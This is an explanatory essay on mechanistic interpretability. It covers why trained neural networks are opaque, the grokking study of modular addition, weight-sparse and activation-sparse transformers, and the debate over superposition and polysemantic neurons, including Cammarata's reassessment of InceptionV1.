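# Inspecting the internal workings of large opaque learned models

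## What makes a learned model opaque

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers set by an automatic procedure called training. Programmers write the code that multiplies and adds these numbers, and they choose the data and the goal of the training, but they do not choose the numbers, which are known as parameters or weights. Learned models write text, rank posts in social media feeds and place orders on financial markets. The largest have trillions of parameters.

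With ordinary software, someone can usually trace a behaviour back to the lines that a programmer wrote to produce it. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a person programmed that in. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives this example in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* and borrows a colleague's phrase to say that generative AI systems, by contrast, are "grown more than they are built". According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), developers need only design the training process, and they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out those mechanisms after training.

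### Neurons, layers and training

Most large learned models are neural networks. The name comes from a simplified model of the human neuron from 1943. Jurafsky and Martin (2020) point out in *Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* that modern language processing no longer draws on the biology. An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results together with a constant (the bias, also a parameter), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

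Suppose a neuron has weights 0.8, −0.3 and 0.5 and a bias of 0.1, and its inputs are 0.5, 2 and 1. Then the sum is

$$0.8\times 0.5-0.3\times 2+0.5\times 1+0.1=0.4$$

and ReLU leaves it at 0.4. If the middle input rises from 2 to 4, the sum drops to −0.2 and the neuron's output is 0. These outputs are activations. They change with every input, while the parameters stay fixed once training is over. A layer is a set of neurons that work side by side on the same inputs, and the next layer takes their activations as its own inputs. Layers between the input and the final output are "hidden".

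Training starts from random parameters and adjusts them by gradient descent, which computes how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves each one a small step in the direction that lowers the error. If the neuron above should have produced 1 instead of 0.4, its squared error is 0.36. One step at an ordinary learning rate of 0.05 changes the weights to 0.83, −0.18 and 0.56 and the bias to 0.16. On the same inputs, the neuron now produces 0.775, and its squared error is about 0.05.

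In a language model, the target is the next piece of text, the error measures how little probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next, and the corrections run back through every layer. Otherwise the arithmetic is much the same, repeated over enormous amounts of data. No one decides what the −0.18 should stand for. There is also no agreed theory of why the procedure works as well as it does. Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the mathematics of deep learning, that the success of these systems exceeds what any single classical framework explains.

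It is also hard to trace how a parameter got its value. Networks train on small batches of data in random order, and the result can depend heavily on that order. If two identical copies of an untrained network see the same examples in different orders, the examples that most influence their final parameters will differ. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, calls a network "training-opaque" when experts cannot tell by inspection how its parameters came from its data. He argues that even a model with two parameters can have this property.

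### The transformer

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Much interpretability work relies on the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, which is the starting value of the token's residual stream. Every layer reads from this stream by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, then multiplies its own result by another matrix and adds it back to the stream. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the original list and everything the earlier layers have added.

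Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between tokens. Each contains several heads working in parallel. A head computes how strongly the current token should draw on every token up to that point, then copies a mixture of information from their streams into the current one. Separate groups of weights determine where a head takes information from and what information it takes. MLP layers consist of neurons much like the one computed above and process each token's stream separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

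Elhage and colleagues start from a transformer with no layers. It predicts from the current token alone, so the best it can learn is which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Adding one attention layer lets earlier tokens affect the prediction too. Their detailed results cover models with one or two attention layers and no MLP layers, and they say they had much less success with MLP neurons.

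Learned models are opaque partly because their neurons have to pass information through a residual stream with far fewer entries. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's entries by a hundred to one. Researchers suspect that models handle this through superposition, in which they represent more features than they have neurons by using overlapping representations.

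Real models are far larger than these examples. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active in any one computation, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). A person who looked at one parameter per second would need about 89,000 years to see them all. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* says the model is a further-trained version of an earlier one. The earlier model's specification, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers, 96 attention heads and 896 "experts", alternative blocks of neurons from which the model selects 16 for each token. The design also uses the company's own versions of attention and residual connections, so a method that works on a standard transformer may need adapting.

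### Burrell's three kinds of opacity

Anyone with enough hardware can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and look at every one of its weights, but the model is still opaque. The usual starting point for explaining this is Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper "How the machine 'thinks'", which separates three kinds of opacity that people tend to confuse. The first is secrecy, where a company or a state keeps the workings of a system to itself. The second is lack of technical skill, since reading and writing code is a specialist ability. The third is a mismatch between the model's mathematical optimisation over a huge number of dimensions and what Burrell calls "the demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation" (quoted in *Data over dialogue*, 2025).

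Publishing the weights removes the secrecy around them, but not around the training data. It also doesn't address the lack of skill or the mismatch. An engineer who can run the model and read all of its code has the skill but still faces the mismatch. Amodei makes the same point about generative AI in general, saying that when such a system summarises a financial document, nobody knows precisely why it chose certain words over others. A model that ranks posts inside a company can be opaque to its users in all three ways, but opaque to the engineers who built it only because of the mismatch.

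According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Burrell separated the kinds of opacity because they call for different remedies. A disclosure rule can deal with secrecy, and training or expert help can deal with lack of skill. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) suggests that systems able to explain their own decisions could address both lack of skill and the mismatch. That seems too optimistic about the mismatch, because a plain-language summary can only pass on to a layperson what somebody already understands about a program. When nobody understands the program, an automatic explanation may be fluent and wrong.

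The depth of the mismatch is disputed. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes systems that people could understand in principle but not in practice from systems that no human, developer or user, is in a position to understand. It argues that machine learning will often produce the second kind, because such systems determine part of their own program without a human necessarily overseeing it. But this shows only that nobody knows the program when training ends. Whether anyone could discover it later depends on the methods for inspecting the system, and has to be judged case by case.

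### Why a weight means nothing alone

A very small network is enough to show where the mismatch begins. Take one input $x$, two hidden neurons and one output. Neuron A has an incoming weight of 2, a bias of −1 and an outgoing weight of 3. For neuron B the numbers are −1, 4 and 5. The network computes

$$f(x)=3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)+5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x+4)$$

At $x=2$, A's activation is 3 and B's is 2, so the output is 9 + 10 = 19.

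The effect of one weight depends on the input and on the network's other parameters, which in a deep network include the weights of every later layer. At $x=0.25$, a small change to A's incoming weight of 2 does not affect the output, because A's sum is negative and ReLU has switched the neuron off. At $x=2$, raising that weight from 2 to 3 raises the output by 6. If A's outgoing weight were −3 instead of 3, the same change would lower the output by 6.

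The position of a weight carries no meaning either. Written out with A first, the parameters are (2, −1, 3, −1, 4, 5). With B first they are (−1, 4, 5, 2, −1, 3). The lists disagree in every place, yet they describe the same function, because the order of addition makes no difference. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule. For any reordering $\pi$ of the neurons in a hidden layer, where neuron $j$ has incoming weights $w_j$, bias $b_j$ and outgoing weights $a_j$, and $\sigma$ is the non-linear function,

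$$\sum_j a_{\pi(j)}\,\sigma(w_{\pi(j)}^{\top}x+b_{\pi(j)})=\sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j^{\top}x+b_j)$$

Ten neurons already allow 3,628,800 orderings.

Even the size of a weight can mislead. If we multiply A's incoming weight and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, A becomes (20, −10, 0.3). At $x=2$ its activation is now 30 instead of 3, but it still contributes 9 to the output. For plain networks with ReLU, *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) identifies reordering and rescaling as the main reasons different parameter lists give the same function. Transformers have another, which Elhage and colleagues note: rotating the whole residual stream, and adjusting the matrices that read and write it, would not change the model's behaviour, so the 512th entry of the stream has no special status.

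Networks that start from different random numbers and train on the same data end up with very different parameters but similar functions. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) reports that some recent work suggests the parameters may lie close together once their neurons are reordered. Within one finished model the order is fixed, so a researcher who studies a neuron today will find it in the same place tomorrow. But no single dictionary can give the meaning of each weight by its position in every model.

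A network also isn't necessarily opaque just because nobody assigned meanings to its hidden parts. Søgaard argues this, and the small network above supports the argument. Nobody gave its weights a meaning, but anyone can plot its output, which falls until $x=0.5$, rises gently until $x=4$ and then climbs steeply.

Søgaard looks at five properties that people have blamed for opacity: size, continuous values, non-linearity, hidden parts without defined meaning, and training in ordered batches. Søgaard tests them by adding one at a time to a model that everyone finds transparent, such as a small decision tree (a nested set of if-else rules). Only size makes it impossible for an expert to say why the model gives the output it does. A decision tree with a million nested rules is as hard to understand as a neural network. A critic could reply that real networks have all these properties at once,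 and that the combination makes them opaque. Søgaard answers that the literature contains no example of a small model that is opaque in this sense, but grants that this does not prove size is the only cause.

If Søgaard is right, people need a shorter description of the model, but a shorter description leaves things out. Some methods can remove 95% of a model's parameters with little loss of performance, but a model that started with a million would still have 50,000, too many for anyone to follow. A much shorter description would be easier to understand but less accurate.

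### Looking inside, and checking the answer

Researchers have three main ways to arrive at such a description. They can read activations, recording them over many inputs to find out what they vary with. For instance, a probe is a simple classifier that learns to recover some property of the input from activations. Researchers can also decompose activations into simpler parts, hoping these make more sense than single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. Finally, they can intervene by changing an activation while the model runs and watching the output. They might set the activation to zero (ablation), add something to it (steering), or replace it with its value from a different run (activation patching).

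Reading a model's activations is, by itself, weak evidence of how the model works. Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes find correlations, so a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. They also point out that the most popular decomposition methods describe activations rather than the weights, which carry out the computation. A good explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes. Sharkey and colleagues therefore define understanding by what it lets a person do, such as predict the model's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or control it more precisely.

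The two-neuron network shows why the choice of inputs matters. Its output rises with $x$ from 1 to 10, so someone who tested only those values might conclude that it always does. But the output at $x=0$ is 20, higher than the 19 at $x=2$. A better explanation is that B affects the output only below $x=4$. This explanation correctly predicts that switching B off will leave the output at $x=5$ unchanged at 27 and cut the output at $x=2$ from 19 to 9. Nobody can check every input to a large model, so confidence in an explanation should depend on how well its predictions have held up in tests, including interventions such as switching off a neuron.

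### Mental words, and what harm requires

Researchers describe what they find in mental terms. Amodei writes of tracing a model's "thinking", and Sharkey and colleagues write of monitoring its "cognition". These words are useful shorthand for functions. Saying that a model *represents* a city means that some pattern in its activations varies with the city and that later computation uses the pattern. Saying that it *plans* a rhyme means that activations early in a line already carry information about the word at the end, and that changing those activations changes the line. The methods above can test both claims, and neither claim implies that the model experiences anything.

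A model does not need to have experiences to cause harm either. Consider a hypothetical model trained to score loan applications by predicting repayment. Gradient descent will reinforce any pattern that lowers the error, including the use of postcode as a stand-in for race. If a bank applies the scores to every applicant and nobody examines what drives them, it will unfairly deny some people loans, even though the model has no malice or any other attitude. The harm comes from the combination of an objective, a process that optimises for it, wide use and weak checking. Applicants can appeal against a loan officer's bad judgement and sometimes win, but United Nations University's *Rational opacity governing intelligence beyond understanding* argues that the ordinary ways of contesting a decision become "largely illusory" when a biased algorithm handles millions of decisions a day.

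## A small network that learned modular addition and was fully explained

Modular addition is addition that wraps round, as on a clock face. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because 10 + 3 = 13 and dividing 13 by 12 leaves a remainder of 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to do this kind of addition with 113 in place of 12, then worked out the method it had learned. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of inputs, few enough to check them all.

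The model has one attention layer with four heads and one MLP layer with 512 neurons. It reads three tokens, *a*, *b* and an equals sign, and gives each of the 113 possible answers a score (a logit). The answer with the highest score is its prediction. The tokens start as arbitrary symbols, so nothing about the token for 5 indicates that it comes after 4.

Nanda and colleagues trained the model on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs, which is typical of memorising. Its accuracy on the test pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

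### The algorithm

The model represents numbers as angles. For a frequency $w=2\pi k/113$, where $k$ is a whole number, the first weights turn the token $a$ into $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, which together give a point on a circle, and do the same for $b$. Adding 113 to a number moves its point round the circle a whole number of times, so the wrapping needs no separate step.

The attention and MLP layers then combine the two angles, using identities from school trigonometry:

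$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin(wa)\cos(wb)+\cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The last step compares the result with each candidate answer $c$:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c))=\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc)+\sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

For any $c$, the values $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are constants, so the model can store them in its output weights. The value of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ reaches its maximum of 1 only when $a+b-c$ is a multiple of 113, which means $c$ is the right answer. The final score is a weighted sum of these cosines over several frequencies.

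The same calculation works with 7 in place of 113. Let $a=5$ and $b=4$, so the right answer is 9 − 7 = 2. At $k=1$ the frequency is $w=2\pi/7$, or about 51.4 degrees. The point for 5 is (−0.223, −0.975) and the point for 4 is (−0.901, −0.434). The identities give

$$\cos(9w)=(-0.223)(-0.901)-(-0.975)(-0.434)\approx-0.223$$

$$\sin(9w)=(-0.975)(-0.901)+(-0.223)(-0.434)\approx0.975$$

which is exactly the point for 2. These are the scores of all seven candidates at three frequencies:

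| Candidate $c$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer here, but with 113 candidates, the right answer scores only slightly higher than the runner-up. Extra frequencies widen that gap. The trained model uses five, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At $k=14$, an answer that is off by eight scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. At $k=35$, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the scores across frequencies rules it out.

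### The evidence

Nanda and colleagues first examined the weights. Using a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, they found that the weights that read in the numbers contain only six sizeable frequencies, of which later parts of the model substantially use five. Ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of those five frequencies, reproduce the weights that lead from the neurons to the answers, with an error below 0.55% of those weights' overall size.

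The MLP layer's activations also fit this explanation. Along each of those ten directions, $\cos(w(a+b))$ or $\sin(w(a+b))$ accounts for more than 90% of their variation. Of the layer's 512 neurons, 433 respond mostly to a single frequency.

All this could still be correlation, so the researchers tested the explanation by changing the model. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the model's scores made its error much larger, while keeping only those five reduced the error by 70%. When they replaced the 433 neurons with the formulas meant to describe them, the error rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. This is unusually strong evidence that the explanation is faithful, since the parts it leaves out were, if anything, increasing the error.

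The explanation also cleared up the late jump in test accuracy. Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much the model depended on them at each stage of training. For the first 1,400 passes, the model only memorised. Between 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually built the trigonometric circuit, while its test error hardly moved. Test accuracy jumped only when the model then shed what it had memorised. The cause seems to be weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training and so favours the circuit, because the circuit needs smaller weights than memorising does. Without weight decay or something like it, the model never made the jump.

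The test results alone would not have shown the 8,000 passes of steady change. But tracking progress this way requires already knowing the final algorithm, and Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when such a jump will happen.

### Similar networks, different algorithms

Small transformers can learn different algorithms for modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. An ordinary one-layer transformer used the algorithm above, which they call the Clock. A version whose attention always weighted the tokens equally used another algorithm, which they call the Pizza.

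The Pizza algorithm also places numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. For any given answer, all the midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the direction of the midpoint reveals the answer. The scores have an extra factor:

$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

This factor makes the algorithm less reliable when two numbers sit nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint falls close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. In the example with 7, the numbers 5 and 4 are neighbours at $k=1$, and the right answer scores 0.90. For 5 and 1, which are almost opposite, it scores only 0.22. The Clock algorithm would give the right answer a score of 1 in both cases. Networks that use the Pizza algorithm compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually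 not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left such a network with one circle, it got 32.8% of pairs right, and with three it got 91.4%.

Both networks answer every pair correctly, but their scores tell them apart because only the Pizza's scores depend on the difference between $a$ and $b$. The networks probably use different methods because the Clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention makes easy, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can produce.

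Many networks used neither algorithm. Among one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy on unseen pairs, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles, and among those with two to four layers, 6% to 12% did. Others arranged the numbers along lines or twisting curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later detailed analysis. An explanation of one network is therefore only a hypothesis about another, even when both perform the same task perfectly.

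A network can look messier than it is if researchers analyze it with the wrong Fourier transform. In earlier work on *multiplication* modulo a prime, networks appeared to use all frequencies at once, which suggested an algorithm less open to interpretation. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that only a few frequencies remain under a transform suited to multiplication, because the network multiplies by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 5 = 3⁵ and 4 = 3⁴. Multiplying 5 by 4 therefore gives 3⁹, which equals 6. The network does the same modulo 113.

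### Measuring how much is understood

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm, but they had described only the MLP layer's inputs and outputs, not how the neurons turn one into the other. This leaves the question of how to measure the size of such a gap.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose using proofs to measure how well someone understands a model. Someone who understands a model should be able to prove that it performs well without trying every input. Shorter proofs and higher guaranteed accuracy indicate better understanding. Where the explanation leaves part of the model's behavior unexplained, the proof must use a worst-case bound.

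They tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These models pay much more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Running a model on all 16.8 million inputs proves its exact accuracy, which is 99.92% on average. This requires no understanding of the model, but it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. A proof that splits the model into its separate paths takes about 34 million operations and guarantees at least 95% accuracy. A proof that uses the whole explanation takes about 2 million but guarantees only 70%.

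The guarantee drops because each part of the model contains small irregularities that nobody can account for, so the explanation is slightly wrong everywhere. These errors mostly cancel out in practice, but a worst-case proof has to allow for them adding up. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the errors cancel, which would make the method much harder to use on models with many layers.

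Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, applied the test to the missing piece of modular addition. They studied networks of the Pizza type and found that the MLP layer estimates an area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one thin rectangle. With enough neurons, the sum approaches an integral that has exactly the form the algorithm needs:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

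From this, Yip and colleagues could prove, without running every input, that the layer's relative error is at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, while the true error is 3% to 5%. Any bound below 100% shows that the explanation captures some of what the layer does, and the gap between the bound and the true error is a fair measure of what it still misses. They also found that their network's overall scores fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, because weaker waves at double the main frequencies compensate where the Pizza algorithm fails. "Fully explained" is therefore about right for the algorithm but overstates how well the neurons are understood.

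### Training networks to be easier to read

Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual effort, even though the network only does modular addition. They say larger models would need automated methods. Another option is to train models that are easier to understand.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons or packing many concepts into one neuron (superposition). For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform the task with the rest of the model fixed at its average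 activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall error.

One task is to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and single channels) and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text.

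A second circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If this explanation is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model omit the second bracket. Gao and colleagues tested this, and the model failed as predicted, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size, because the explanation predicted a mistake that the researchers then found. However, they picked the circuits by hand for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of a researcher's time.

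A single weight in an ordinary network means very little on its own, but *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that in models trained to be sparse, a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained one by one, far more than in ordinary models.

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability. Gao and colleagues could not scale these models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they do not expect such models ever to match the most capable ones.

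Limiting the activations takes less computation than limiting the weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on short children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. They built it so that researchers could try out other methods on a model with known parts. Given a sentence about a hungry boy who "went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons are enough to recover 95% of that probability, and switching them off cuts it to about a fifth. For 14 of 15 other prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough, and the median circuit had 12. An ordinary model reached the same error with an eighth as many neurons, but its neurons were much harder to describe.

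In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) scaled a related approach to a model with 1.3 billion parameters, using an estimated 8 to 14 times the usual training compute. That is far more practical than weight-sparse training. But Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2,000 times as many parameters, and identifying features that people can name does not yet fully explain what the model does with them.

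### Could a person grasp the explanation?

The modular addition network is easy to follow once explained because its algorithm uses mathematics that people already knew. A more capable model may rely on ideas that nobody has had yet. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people could learn such ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess and plays better than any human.

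Researchers looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separated the lines of play it chose from the ones it rejected. To keep only teachable concepts, they trained a weaker version of the program on example positions and checked whether it improved on new ones. This removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. They then dropped more than a quarter of the rest because those concepts did not seem specific to AlphaZero's games as opposed to human games.

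Four grandmasters tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. One concept involved luring an opponent into a small pawn move that only mattered much later, when it made a queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster who studied it missed all four puzzles at first and solved two of four afterwards.

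These results are encouraging but weak. Each player solved only 12 or 16 puzzles per round, so the smallest gain was a single puzzle. The study had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Answers were also scored as correct if they matched AlphaZero's move, which a player can learn to choose without knowing exactly why it is good. The grandmasters' comments suggest that they understood some of the reasons.

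That may satisfy chess players, but probably not scientists. Mario Krenn, who works on AI for physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions soon that physicists cannot understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), a summary of a magazine extract from a book by Grace Huckins. Physics has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and physicists want to be able to explain their methods to each other. Krenn still thinks that new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into pieces small enough for people to follow. That depends on the solutions having such pieces, and Gao and colleagues warn that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

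## The neuron that responded to both cats and cars

InceptionV1 is an image-recognition network that Google researchers introduced in 2014. It sorts photographs into a thousand categories, and early work in mechanistic interpretability relied on it heavily. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found that even its mysterious neurons usually had a simple explanation. The best-known exception responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. According to AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, nobody could find an underlying feature that explained why it responded to both animals and vehicles.

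Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic, and they make a network hard to interpret. When this neuron fires, a researcher learns only that the picture contains a cat's face, a cat's legs or a car. The neuron's weights are ambiguous too. If it feeds another neuron that also responds to three unrelated things, the single weight between them could represent any of nine relations, most of which may be accidental. The possibilities multiply over many layers, so a researcher who traces a circuit through such neurons may describe a computation that the network never performs.

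The leading explanation was superposition. If a network needs more features than it has neurons, it could store each feature as a pattern across several neurons, and each neuron would then take part in several patterns. *Zoom In* included a circuit in which this seemed to happen, with a car feature spreading into a set of neurons for dogs. On this view, researchers can't understand the network by studying neurons directly. They first have to recover the patterns, and sparse autoencoders are meant to do that.

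### Five features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and others at Anthropic, worked out when a network gains from storing features this way. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, survey the theory that has grown up around it. The toy model takes a list of feature values $x$, squeezes it into a shorter list $h$, and tries to restore the original:

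$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction in which the model stores one feature. The entry of $W^{\top}W$ in row $i$ and column $j$ measures how far directions $i$ and $j$ overlap. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise the loss

$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2\Big]$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs.

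If all the directions were at right angles, nothing would overlap and the model could restore every feature perfectly. But a space with two dimensions has room for only two such directions. A model with five features and two dimensions can therefore store two features and drop the other three, or it can spread all five directions evenly round a circle, 72° apart. Neighbouring directions then overlap by cos 72° = 0.31, and the others by cos 144° = −0.81. With a bias of −0.31, the model computes the following:

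| Feature | Only 1 active: before bias | Output | 1 and 3 active: before bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, the bias exactly cancels the false signals in its two neighbours, and ReLU removes the negative signals. But the bias also lowers feature 1's own output from 1 to 0.69. Making all five directions about a fifth longer, and adjusting the bias to match, would bring that output back to 1, but a feature with a value of 0.5 would still come out as 0.28.

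When features 1 and 3 are active together, the model outputs neither of them and instead outputs feature 2, which was absent. No other way of reading $h$ would solve this, because the two directions add up to exactly the vector that feature 2 would produce on its own at a value of 0.62. When neighbouring features such as 1 and 2 are both active, the model restores each of them to 1 and outputs no other feature.

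The five-way arrangement reduces error only if such collisions are rare enough. Suppose the features are equally important and always either 0 or 1. If each is active 1% of the time, the five-way arrangement has an expected error of about 0.006, compared with about 0.030 for a model that stores two features perfectly and outputs a constant for the other three. If each feature is active half the time, the five-way arrangement has an error of 1.47, compared with 0.75 for the other model.

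Superposition also depends on the ReLU. In the simplest case, two features share one dimension, and the first pushes a number up while the second pushes it down. Applying ReLU to the number gives the first feature, and applying it to the number's negative gives the second, as long as the two are rarely active together. Shi and colleagues note that a linear readout, which can only multiply the number and add a constant, leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained, however sparse the features are. In larger spaces, a linear readout needs a width that grows almost with the square of the number of features active at once. Methods that search for the sparsest explanation of $h$ can work with a width that grows roughly in proportion to that number.

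Superposition would explain both why polysemantic neurons exist and why their triggers look so arbitrary. In the example, the first entry of $h$ is positive for features 1, 2 and 5, whatever those features are. Five features can be arranged around the circle in 12 orders, all with the same loss. One entry might therefore respond to both cat faces and car fronts only because of the random parameters that training started from. But the toy model shows only that superposition can arise under certain conditions, and the cat-and-car neuron could have had another cause.

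### Cammarata's second look

Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers behind *Zoom In*, now thinks it did. In October 2026 Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of nearly 26,000 words arguing that he and much of the field had misread the evidence. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, praised it, and an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history", according to Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*.

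Cammarata's new explanation is that the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article. This kind of explanation is better than a list of triggers because it makes a new prediction, that the neuron should also respond to V shapes in pictures with no cat or car.

Cammarata has also changed his mind about the car feature that spread into dog neurons. He and Chris Olah had thought the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to read back out. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination. If so, the network was not storing the car feature there. He also knows of no published second circuit with the right structure, which leaves very little direct evidence for an idea that influenced years of research.

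His most interesting evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original network, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He kept the size and training data the same but added architectural improvements that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn, and he puts the share of easily interpreted neurons in the new last layer at 99% to 100%. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, and in larger versions these split into neurons for particular kinds. If networks combined unrelated things whenever they ran short of neurons, the small versions should have had the most neurons that responded to unrelated things.

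Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new uses from its existing ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated triggers. Because a person can invent a chain of associations between almost any two things, an explanation like this could be made up after the fact. Watching the neuron during training partly addresses this problem, since the uses have to appear in the order the explanation predicts.

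### Counting neurons with one job

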